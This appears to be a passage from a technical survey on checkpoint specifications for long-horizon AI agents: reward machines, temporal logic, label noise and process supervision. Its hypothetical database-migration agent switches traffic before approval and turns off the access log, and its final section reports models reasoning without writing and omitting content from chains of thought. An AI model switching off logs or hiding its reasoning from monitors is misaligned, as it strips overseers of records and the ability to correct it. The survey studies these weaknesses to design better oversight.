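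DCIL-II learns only one fixed sequence, and during training it must be able to restart the agent from states along the demonstration, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a real robot. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2025) extends it to many sequences, which a planner takes from a hand-drawn map. The paper compares four agents. One saw only the final goal, and another saw only the current intermediate goal. The third saw the current and next goals, and the fourth saw the current and final goals.

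In a corridor maze with the same kind of car, the agent that saw only the current goal never got above 20% success, because it often entered a junction too late to turn. The agent that saw only the final goal reached just over half of the test goals. The two agents that saw the current goal plus either the next or the final one reached all of them. When the task was to move a cart while balancing a pole on it, all four agents mostly succeeded, but the current-goal agent was slower because it braked at every intermediate goal. In a maze with a rolling ball, the agent that saw the current and next goals was the fastest and most stable. The agent that saw the current and final goals learned more slowly, probably because it had to estimate rewards much further ahead and handle many more combinations of goals.

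Looking two goals ahead is not always enough, as Serris and colleagues acknowledge. If the database agent follows the order N, M, B, A, S and sees only N and M, it has no reason to avoid overwriting the only backup when it starts the new database, because the mistake blocks only B, the third goal. An author could instead narrow the first checkpoint to "the new database is running and the backup is intact". This works however many goals the agent sees, but only if the author anticipates the problem.

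### Results on long tasks

OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks, is the usual test for reaching distant goals. Paths through its largest maze can take thousands of steps, according to *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026). Jeon and Lee tested their method, DCRL, on the five hardest long tasks in September 2026. The last column gives the best result on each task from any earlier "flat" method, meaning one that uses no intermediate goals when the agent acts.

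| Task | DCRL (flat) | SHARSA (with intermediate goals) | Best earlier flat method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 93% | 42% | 79% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 87% | 55% | 53% |
| Rearranging four cubes | 37% | 74% | 41% |
| Rearranging eight cubes | 5% | 15% | 0% |

DCRL averaged 64% and SHARSA 55%. DCRL uses intermediate states only in training. It repeatedly halves a stretch of a recorded run until it reaches single steps. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first and multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. A stretch of 1,024 steps needs only ten rounds of multiplication, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. A second training objective finds shortcuts by combining pieces of different runs.

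The choice of where to cut the runs hardly affected DCRL's success. In the giant maze, random cuts gave 92% success and midpoints 93%, but learning the long pieces before the short ones reduced success to 18%. Intermediate states used this way evidently don't need to mean anything, unlike checkpoints that a person has to read.

The cube tasks are the exception to DCRL's lead, although they are shorter than the maze. Explicit intermediate goals still help there, and Jeon and Lee leave the reason open. Success also remains low on CALVIN, a test in which a robot arm must finish four different subtasks in sequence. DCRL completed all four in 8% of runs, compared with 3% for the best method with intermediate goals. DCRL also assumes that an action's result is always predictable, which is a poor fit for a company's servers.

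### What a sequence of goals cannot express

An agent can reach every goal in order and still break a rule that the sequence can't express, such as "Never let outsiders read the records". The agent earns rewards for reaching N, B, M, A and S, and loses nothing if E holds along the way. Demonstrations don't teach such rules either. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (Torrey, 2020) distinguishes objectives from "anti-objectives", events that cause failure. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a successful demonstration shows the player fetching a key, but not that touching the rolling skull is fatal. Torrey's agent learns this by dying during practice, and a database agent would have to learn about E by leaking records.

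"While" fails for a similar reason. A company may want the old database to stay available to customers while the agent copies the records. The agent can reach both goals, "old database available" and "copy complete", with a two-hour outage between them. "At most once" fails because a repetition usually leaves the goal condition true. If the agent emails every customer twice about the move, "customers have received the email" still holds. Records can sometimes help, as they do for B and A. "The log shows exactly one email per customer" is a condition on a single state, but it is only as reliable as the log.

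A sequence enforces order only loosely. Suppose the agent switches traffic early, while it is still pursuing A. It gets no reward for S, but no penalty either. Once the approval arrives, S becomes the current goal, and the agent passes it immediately because traffic is already going to the new database. The agent therefore collects every reward in the run N, B, M, S, A, even though it broke the rule that approval comes first. A sequence is also too strict about B, M and A, because it fixes one order for them when the specification allows any.

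An agent needs memory to visit states in a set order. Suppose a delivery robot must visit room 1 and then room 2, both off the same corridor. When the robot is in the corridor, its state may be exactly the same before and after it visits room 1, so a policy that receives only this state and the final goal cannot determine which room comes next. DCIL-II's index provides the memory for a single chain of goals. An automaton, a small machine that changes its internal state as events occur, can provide it for more complicated rules.

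## Writing checkpoints as temporal logic and automata

Temporal logic can express rules that a sequence of goals cannot, such as "never", "while" and "at most once". A program can translate a formula into an automaton, which tracks what has already happened in a run. This only works if the automaton receives correct information about which conditions hold at each step, and in practice the source of that information is often the weakest part.

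### Four operators

Engineers first used linear temporal logic to verify computer systems, according to Yang and colleagues. The standard version describes runs that never end. Most agents' runs end, so *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version for finite runs. A formula combines yes-or-no conditions using "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and operators that refer to time.

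| Operator | Written | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later moment of the run |
| Always | G p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| Next | X p | the run has a next moment, and p holds then |
| Until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first moment. "Next" is useful when two conditions must not coincide. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, tell a robot to go to a button and then to a cylinder, and never to enter a blue region:

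F(button ∧ X F cylinder) ∧ G ¬blue

Without the X, a robot standing near a button and a cylinder at the same time would complete the first part at once.

The database task becomes

F S ∧ (¬S U B) ∧ (¬S U M) ∧ (¬S U A) ∧ G ¬E.

In words, live traffic eventually goes to the new database, but not until a test restore has succeeded, the copied records match the originals, and a named person has approved the switch. People outside the company can never read the records. The formula leaves out N because S cannot hold without N. It doesn't need a separate "eventually B" because "¬S U B" already requires B to come true.

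This formula is slightly looser than the checkpoint specification. "Until" lets B and S come true at the same moment, whereas the specification requires B to hold in an earlier state than S. Writing ¬S U (B ∧ ¬S) fixes this. F S also accepts a run that switches traffic to the new database and later switches it back. An author who wants S to hold at the end can write F(S ∧ ¬X true), because only the last moment of a run has no next moment.

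The other rules that a sequence of goals could not express are now easy to write. If O means "the old database is available", then O U M requires it to stay available until the copy is complete. If m is true only at steps where the agent emails every customer, then G(m → ¬X F m) allows at most one such email.

### From formula to automaton

An automaton has a finite number of internal states. It starts in one of them, reads which conditions hold at each step of the run, and moves to another internal state or stays put. It accepts the run if it finishes in an internal state marked as accepting.

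The automaton for the database formula has ten internal states. Eight of them record which of B, M and A have held so far, from none to all three. The other two are "done", which is accepting, and "failed". At each step the automaton follows these rules:

1. If E holds, it moves to "failed" and stays there for good.
2. Otherwise, it adds whichever of B, M and A hold now to its record.
3. If S holds, it moves to "done" if the record is complete and to "failed" if it is not.

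Once in "done", it leaves only if E holds. The table traces a run that passes and one that fails.

| Step | First run | Automaton | Second run | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N comes true | nothing recorded | N comes true | nothing recorded |
| 2 | B comes true | B | B comes true | B |
| 3 | M comes true | B, M | M comes true | B, M |
| 4 | A comes true | B, M, A | S comes true | failed |
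| 5 | S comes true | done | A comes true | failed |

An agent that followed a sequence of goals would have collected every reward in the second run. Here the run stays in "failed" even if the agent undoes the switch, gets the approval and switches again.

Automata can get very large. If k conditions must come before S in any order, the automaton has 2ᵏ + 2 internal states, which is ten for three conditions and over a million for twenty. The general case is worse. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) notes that the computation needed for translation can grow double-exponentially with the number of conditions, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

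Large automata are also hard to read, which defeats part of the purpose of writing a specification. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) avoids translating whole formulas for this reason. It uses a small hand-written automaton for the main stages of the task, and temporal formulas only to define the events that move the automaton from one stage to the next. These formulas can refer to measurements and time intervals. For example, the database automaton could move on when "the error rate has stayed below 1% for ten minutes", without needing internal states to count the minutes.

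### Reward machines and the product

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by a set of internal states, a starting state, terminal states that end the run, and rules for moving between internal states and assigning a reward at each step. In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot reaches the coffee machine. Reaching the office then earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward.

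To turn the database automaton into a reward machine, a designer could give a reward of 1 for the move into "done". The designer should either end the run at "done" or withhold the reward until the run ends. Otherwise, the agent could expose the records after receiving the reward.

The reward depends on history, but ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the current state is enough to predict it. The delivery robot in the corridor had this problem. Training the agent on the product of the environment and the machine solves it. Each state of the product is a pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's internal state. "In the corridor, room 1 not yet visited" and "in the corridor, room 1 visited" are now different states, so the policy can choose a different action in each.

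Learning on the product then works as follows:

1. The agent sees the pair (s, u) and chooses an action a.
2. The environment moves to a new state s′.
3. The labelling function reports which conditions hold.
4. The machine uses this report to move to u′ and give a reward r.
5. The learning algorithm updates its estimate of how good the action was.

In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, Q(s, u, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in the pair (s, u). The last step moves this estimate a little way toward

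r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′),

where γ is the discount and the maximum is over the actions available next. This is the usual update with u added. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy earns the same return on the product as it does with the original environment and machine, so existing algorithms need no changes.

Access to the machine also lets the program learn more from each step. When the database agent obtains an approval, the program can compute what the machine would have done from each of its other internal states and update the estimates for those states too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these hypothetical steps counterfactual experiences. The method resembles hindsight relabelling, but it changes the agent's recorded progress instead of its goal.

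A new formula normally requires a new machine and new training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reduce this work by training one skill for each basic condition and combining the skills when a new formula arrives. Each skill keeps track of which conditions have changed on the way, so their robot can combine "reach the button" with "avoid blue" without further training. A skill that only learned to go to the button might take the shortest route through a blue region. They prove that the method works if the agent can reach the necessary states, and they also assume that actions have predictable results.

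### What an agent can learn from finite data

Even with the right formula, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good policy for every temporal objective. Yang and colleagues study a common guarantee in learning theory, which requires the algorithm to produce, after a finite number of tries, a policy that is with high probability almost as likely to satisfy the formula as the best possible policy. They prove that an algorithm can do this in every environment only if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether it satisfies the formula. "p holds now and at the next step" meets this condition. "Eventually p" and "always p" do not, because p could first come true or first fail after any fixed number of steps.

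Their proof uses pairs of environments that look alike. Suppose an agent has two buttons and wants to reach a good room eventually. Each press of one button opens the door to the good room with a tiny probability p, and each press of the other opens the door to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Pressing either button forever is certain to open its door, but the agent doesn't know which door that is until it opens.

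In N tries, the chance that any door opens is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, a million tries give the agent at most a 0.1% chance of learning anything, and otherwise it has to guess. More tries would help with this value of p, but for any number of tries, a small enough p makes the chance just as low. "Never enter the dead end" has the same problem.

A deadline removes this problem. If the agent must reach the good room within 10,000 steps and p is one in a billion, even the right button succeeds only about once in 100,000 runs, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Knowing a lower bound on p also helps. If p is at least 0.001, about 4,600 tries give a 99% chance of seeing a door open.

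Most checkpoint specifications can have a deadline, because most agents work under a limit on time or steps. The result is a bigger problem for an agent that runs indefinitely under a rule like "never let outsiders read the records", because a configuration that leaks once in a billion steps may look safe throughout training.

### What each formalism can express

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of writing objectives. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ranking the other can. Temporal logic ranks policies by their probability of satisfying a formula, while reward machines rank them by average discounted return.

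Reward machines can express everything that ordinary rewards can, because an ordinary reward is a reward machine with one internal state. The paper proves that reward machines and temporal logic can each express a task that the other cannot, and that the same is true of three further formalisms, including one that ranks policies by their long-run average reward per step.

Reward machines are better when a company wants to rank several outcomes, such as migrations with no downtime, a minute of downtime or an hour, because a yes-or-no formula cannot rank them.

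In other cases, temporal logic can express a ranking that a discounted return cannot. Suppose an agent at a door either waits or goes through, and goes through with probability x at each step. The formula "eventually go through" is satisfied with probability 1 for every x above zero and with probability 0 when x is zero, so it ranks all agents with positive x equally, and above the agent that never moves. A discounted return changes continuously with x, so if it is the same for every positive x, it must be the same at zero too. A reward machine would therefore have to treat some agents that go through as better than others, or treat the agent that never moves as equally good.

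Both formalisms are also unable to keep an unlimited count, because their automata have finitely many states. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a state if that number is unlimited. Similarly, if the database agent may open any number of temporary accounts, no finite automaton can check that it closes exactly as many as it opens. A finite automaton can check this if the company allows at most ten open accounts at a time.

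The most expressive formalisms in the comparison can represent every policy ranking that the others can, but according to the paper, they probably can't be optimized in general. For checkpoints, it makes sense to use a formula to define which runs are acceptable and a reward to rank those runs by cost or speed.

### Errors in the labels

The automaton's only input is the output of the labelling function, so a labelling error can cause a bad run to pass or a good one to fail even if the formula is correct. In simulators, the labelling function is usually a few lines of code with access to the full state. On a real server, it may be a script that parses logs or a language model that labels screenshots.

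Rare conditions are particularly hard to label. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that detects coffee machines on a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain one. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a coffee machine is present. When it reports a coffee machine, there is only a 65% chance that one is there, because it can go wrong in so many empty cells. If E held in one state out of a thousand, an equally good sensor for E would be right in only 9% of its alarms.

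The automaton's memory makes this worse because it turns a momentary error into a permanent one. Suppose the checker for E wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time, independently at each step. In a run of 200 steps where E never holds, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, which sends the automaton to "failed" permanently. Errors about B can instead credit the agent with a test it never ran. If the checker has the same 1% chance at each step of wrongly reporting that the agent tested the backup, there is an 87% chance that the automaton records B by the end. A checker with a small error rate per step can therefore be too unreliable for a condition that the automaton checks at every step.

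Parac and colleagues reduce the damage by keeping a probability for each internal state instead of committing to one. When the coffee sensor fires, their robot assigns a probability of 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee", and the policy takes both numbers as input. The robot might then visit another coffee machine before going to the office. Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the state machine from noisy runs. It samples from the probabilities to turn each run into several definite versions, then looks for a simple state machine that explains most of them. It learns a new one when the current one too often gives the wrong outcome for a run. Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods that used handwritten state machines, and better than a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the history.

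These results depend on the agent knowing for certain whether a finished run succeeded and on errors being independent. A company could not take either for granted. If the coffee sensor fires three times in the same cell, Parac and colleagues' update raises the probability of "has coffee" from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. That is reasonable if each reading is new evidence. But a language model that misreads a log entry will probably misread it again, so asking it three times would raise confidence without adding much information.

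Another approach is to learn the labelling function. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, note that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use handwritten labels taken from a simulator. They instead train a classifier on a fixed set of runs in which every state is correctly labelled with the conditions it meets. The agent can then pursue any reward machine built from those conditions, using the classifier to calculate its own rewards. In a grid world and a simulated robot task, it learned behaviours that never appeared in the labelled runs, and outperformed agents that learned whole tasks without breaking them into conditions. Because the agent also trains against the classifier's mistakes, it may learn to reach states that only look like the checkpoint.

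*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) presents a method that learns both the labels and the machine from raw observations and rewards. The method generally received more reward than recurrent networks, with the clearest advantage on tasks where the agent always had to avoid certain items. However, the researchers gave it the correct number of conditions, and the conditions it learns have no names, so an auditor would first have to work out what each one means.

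### When the automaton suggests a poor route

An automaton also shows how many stages remain, and many training methods give the agent a bonus for reducing that number. This can mislead the agent, because a route with fewer stages is not necessarily shorter.

Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, tested this on a 16-by-16 grid with obstacles. The agent had to reach region D, either by visiting A and then B, or by visiting C. The route through C has one stage fewer, but the obstacles make it much longer. An earlier method gave a bonus each time the number of remaining stages fell. Two stages remain at the start (C, then D), and two still remain after the agent visits A (B, then D), so visiting A earns nothing, while visiting C earns a bonus. With this method, the agent was drawn toward C and rarely completed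 the task.

Nothing pulled an agent with no bonus toward C, so it did well. Balakrishnan and colleagues' own method also did well. Its bonus is based on the estimated distance to the next region and from there to the end, which makes the two routes look about equally good.

A bonus can still help. In another test, the agent had to visit three corners of a 25-by-25 grid in order. Neither the agent with no bonus nor the one with a bonus for completed stages learned anything useful in 50,000 rounds of training, while the distance-based method learned relatively quickly. But distance is much harder to define on a server than on a grid. For example, there is no obvious way to measure how far a database agent is from a successful test restore.

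The same problem could arise in the database task. Suppose copying through an export file takes two checkpoints and copying through a live link takes three. Counting checkpoints would favour the export file even if it took two days and the live link took an hour.

Adalat and Belardinelli reduce the problem of rare rewards by giving each condition a value between 0 and 1. If 95% of the records match, M is 0.95. "Eventually" takes the highest value over time, "always" takes the lowest, and "and" takes the lowest value among its parts. In their tests, graded rewards matched or outperformed yes-or-no ones. But taking the lowest value can hide progress. If the agent has not yet tested the backup, B is 0, so the whole formula stays at 0 while M rises from 0.10 to 0.95.

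### Learning without building the automaton

Brozovich and colleagues (November 2026) do not use an automaton. They train one network, the predictor, to estimate from the run so far the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses actions using the current state and the predictor's internal features. The idea is that to predict well, the predictor must store whatever information the automaton would have stored.

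They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. It had to keep returning to two landmarks, go to a fourth landmark whenever it touched a third, and avoid both a red landmark and another robot. Their method earned 25% more reward than the better of two methods that were given the automaton, although it took longer to learn. A simple classifier could identify the automaton's state from the predictor's features with over 99% accuracy.

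The method can also handle counting. In a grid world, the agent had to do one errand n times and then another exactly n times, for as large an n as possible. Four of five training runs reached n = 9, and the fifth got stuck at n = 1. The rival method reached n = 2, and its automaton needed 137 internal states to count to 15.

The theory behind the method assumes that different internal states of the automaton always give different chances of success. This may often be false. A database agent that has only tested the backup could be exactly as likely to succeed as one that has only obtained approval. The predictor could then be accurate without distinguishing the two states, even though the agent has different work left to do in each. A predictor also gives an auditor only a probability, while an automaton shows which rule a run broke.

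### From plain language to a formula

Few managers will write temporal logic themselves. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which programs translate ordinary-language commands into formal ones, and say this works in many cases. The harder problem is that an ordinary sentence often has several exact meanings. "Get approval before switching traffic" could mean any of the following.

| Reading | Traffic switched, then approved | Approved, switched, undone, switched again |
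|---|---|---|
| No traffic until there is an approval: ¬S U A | Fails | Passes |
| Traffic is on the new database at or after some approval: F(A ∧ F S) | Passes | Passes |
| Every switch needs its own approval | Fails | Fails |

All three translations are reasonable, and a manager who cannot read the formulas cannot tell if the wrong one was chosen. But the manager can say whether each of the two runs should pass. So a program that proposes a formula could also produce a few short runs that pass under some readings and fail under others, and ask the manager which ones should pass.

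## Judging steps instead of states: process supervision

Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps of a run, such as a line in a mathematical argument, a command on a server or a passage of the agent's written reasoning. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Checkpoints are more frequent than a final test and usually less frequent than step-by-step feedback. They also test the state that the agent's steps produce rather than the steps themselves. This difference hardly matters in mathematics, where researchers did much of the early work on process supervision, but it matters a great deal on a server.

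### How a process reward model works

A reward model is a model that scores another model's work. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a process reward model at OpenAI for MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems:

1. They trained a version of GPT-4 to write solutions with one step per line.
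2. People labelled each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for example valid but a poor idea). The training used labels only up to the first incorrect step.
3. A second version of GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. After each step, it outputs the probability that the step is correct.
4. A program multiplies these probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct, and uses the result as the solution's score.

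If the model gives each of five steps a probability of 0.98, the solution scores 0.90. If it gives one of the five 0.30 instead, the score falls to 0.28, so one low-rated step is enough to give a solution a low score. Multiplying also favours short solutions, since a solution with 40 steps at 0.98 scores only 0.45.

The simplest use of these scores is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also use step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the feedback arrives at the step where the mistake happened. They then have to choose whether to add the scores or combine them another way, and the choice changes what the agent learns.

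Labels are the expensive part of process supervision. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 of them, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make each label more informative, they mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model had to be wrong about at least one step. In a smaller simulation, each label collected this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

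### The 2023 comparison with outcome supervision

Lightman and colleagues compared their process reward model with an outcome reward model on 500 problems that neither had trained on. Each picked one solution per problem from as many as 1,860. The process model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both the outcome model and majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

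But the outcome model's training set was about ten times larger than the process model's and shared no solutions with it. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with much smaller models, in which the large process model replaced the human labellers. They trained three groups of reward models on identical solutions. The first group received a label for every step, the second a single label from the large model for the whole solution, and the third a label from an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set.

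Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than checking the answer. An answer check gives a false pass to a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. Part of the apparent advantage of process supervision over answer checking therefore comes from better judgment of whole solutions, and would remain without step labels.

The lead held up on recent exam questions, where each method chose from 100 solutions.

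| Exam | Questions | Outcome model | Process model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

These experiments tested only how well a reward model picks among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the results don't show that such training would produce a better problem solver. The paper cites an earlier study of grade-school mathematics in which the two kinds of supervision led to similar final performance.

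### Steps and states in the database example

A labeller can judge a line of algebra from what is on the page, but whether a command on a server works depends on a state that the labeller mostly can't see.

In the earlier example, the copy command reports success but drops ten thousand rows. If the agent chose the right command and settings, and a network fault caused the loss, each step deserves a positive label. The loss shows up only when someone compares the two databases and finds that M, "the copied records match the originals", is false.

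Now suppose the agent switches off the access log because logging slows down the copying, and switches it on again afterwards. The agent still reaches all five checkpoints in a permitted order, and outsiders never gain access to the records. But the company has no record of who read them during the hour the log was off. Someone reading the commands would probably notice the one that switched off the log, even though nobody had thought to put the log in the specification.

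Judging steps can therefore catch problems that the author of a specification didn't foresee. But the judge must assess every step, including those that are merely unusual. An agent that copies the records by a method the judge has never seen may lose marks, whereas any method that works passes under M.

Agents also make mistakes and recover from them. If the database agent mistypes a command, reads the error message and corrects the command, the mistake will lower the whole run's score when that score is computed by multiplying step probabilities. It doesn't affect whether the run passes its checkpoints. Models that reason at length before answering pose the same problem for step scoring, since they often try an approach and then drop it.

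### Getting step scores from outcomes

Developers can score a step without human labels by having an agent finish the task many times from the point just after that step and counting how often it succeeds. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) cite several methods from 2024 that derive step scores from outcomes, and work from 2025 that trains a reasoning model directly on outcomes. They think these results suggest that the statistical benefits of process supervision may be less fundamental than people had thought.

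Jia and colleagues prove that the obvious score for a step, the chance of success after it, can train the agent to do the wrong thing. They also prove that the advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success, does not have this problem.

Suppose, for example, that the database agent's run has three steps: choosing a copying method, preparing it and copying the records. A reference agent, whose runs supply the scores, chooses an export file half the time and a live link the other half. The export file works 60% of the time whatever the agent does. The live link always works with the right last setting, but the reference agent usually gets that setting wrong, so its live-link runs succeed only 10% of the time. The reference agent's chance of success at the start is therefore 35%.

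| Route | Chance of success at each step | Sum | Advantage of each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export file | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.80 | +0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Live link, right setting | 0.10, 0.10, 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.25, 0, +0.90 | 0.65 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of the chances picks the export file and fails 40% of the time. The advantages along a route add up to its final chance of success minus the 35% at the start, so an agent that maximizes their sum also maximizes its chance of success. The live link still gets a negative score at the first step, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would avoid it.

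Estimating these chances requires restarting the environment from the middle of a run. That is easy for a mathematics problem, where the state is just the text so far. On a server, it requires a prepared starting state for every step to be scored.

### How much the final result reveals about each step

Two theoretical results seem to conflict on whether outcomes alone contain enough information. Jia and colleagues prove that, if the recorded runs cover the environment well enough, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, meaning that the extra data grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps, H.

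They start from n recorded runs with only the total reward of each. A program searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, and then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. For any policy π, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated average total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n),

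where K is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures coverage. To find C, take every action in every state at every step, divide how often π takes it by how often the policy behind the recorded runs took it, and keep the largest ratio. If C stays the same, a task twice as long needs at most about eight times as many runs for the same guarantee.

Suppose the recorded agent on the ten-by-ten grid chose right or up at random, and we want to evaluate a policy that alternates between them, right first. The random agent follows this exact path about once in 131,072 runs, because 17 of the 18 moves are free choices. But it often reaches the same cells by other paths, so the policy is at most about 10 times as likely as the random agent to make any single move from a given cell. The theorem uses this smaller ratio as C, rather than the ratio of 131,072 for the whole path.

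This works because a cell doesn't record how the agent got there. If the state included the whole path, as it does for a language model that reads everything it has written, only one path would lead to each state. C would then be 131,072, and the same guarantee would need almost 13,000 times as many runs.

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) studies processes where this kind of coverage fails, including chip factories and AI reasoning. He notes that C grows exponentially with the length of the process in his setting. The two results differ because Jia and colleagues assume that C stays moderate.

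Emadi asks how many final results someone needs to tell whether step t went right or wrong. Right after step t, the two possibilities differ by an amount Δ², measured by a statistic called the χ²-divergence. Every later step blurs the difference, because good and bad intermediate products can end up in the same condition. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² of it is left at the end. Telling the two possibilities apart with a total error of at most ε then takes at least

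(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

runs, which grows exponentially with the number of steps between t and the end. For a product that is either good or defective and has a 4% chance of switching at every stage, η is about 0.85.

Repeating the rest of the task many times from the same point has limited value when the results are correlated. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, then any number of repeats is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten.

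The two papers also measure different things. Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's average reward, and a step that barely affects the reward can't add much to that error. Emadi asks whether a particular step went wrong. When the final results carry too little information to tell, the step also has little effect on them. With 10,000 runs, a step that can't be judged from the final results under Emadi's formula changes the success rate by at most about half a percentage point. Someone who cares only about the success rate could ignore any one such step, although many small losses can add up.

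The approval in the database example, by contrast, is a mandated checkpoint that has no effect on whether the migration works. The signal from it is therefore zero from the start, and no number of successful migrations would reveal whether anyone approved them.

### Where to put the checks

Emadi turns his bound into a formula for how far back from the final result someone can judge a step. With n runs and a fixed tolerance for error, this critical horizon is approximately

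H_crit ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η).

His example is a chip factory with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers, where Δ² is 0.2. If η is 0.85, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so a final test can't reliably evaluate the earliest stages, and the factory needs at least one check along the way. If η is 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, so the final test is enough.

The number of wafers has a much weaker effect. Doubling it at η = 0.85 extends the horizon by only about four stages. An extra check has a far larger effect, because the signal from each stage only has to last until the next check. With the same values and no error term, the formula gives the following numbers for the stage that is hardest to judge.

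| Checks | Longest distance to the next check | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Final test only | 50 stages | About 17,000 |
| One halfway | 25 stages | About 290 |
| One every ten stages | 10 stages | About 25 |

Emadi proves that if every stage blurs the signal equally, spacing the checks equally makes the hardest stage as easy to judge as possible. If some stages blur it more than others, the best schedule puts each check as far from the last one as the available data allow. With 50 runs and Δ² = 0.2, a gap could cover 21 stages where η is 0.9, but only three where η is 0.5. If the amount of data may grow only polynomially with the process length H, the number of checks has to grow at least as fast as H / log H, which is almost in proportion to the length.

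On a server, the blurring varies a lot. A dropped record usually stays dropped, so η is close to 1 and a comparison many steps later will still detect it. A temporary change to the access settings may leave no trace once the agent has changed them back. The rule therefore calls for few checks on things that persist and a check just before any step that overwrites evidence. It assumes that the author can estimate η. A factory can do this from thousands of similar wafers, but a company that migrates its customer database once has no comparable data to estimate it from.

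### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many process supervisors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make this supervision possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

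The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve competition problems without writing down any working, even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best of the models tested earlier, the figure was about six minutes. If a model writes only its answer, a process reward model has a single step to score, and process supervision becomes outcome supervision.

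The trend probably comes from general progress rather than anything peculiar to one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

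Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated their lack of control as reassuring. In later tests, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

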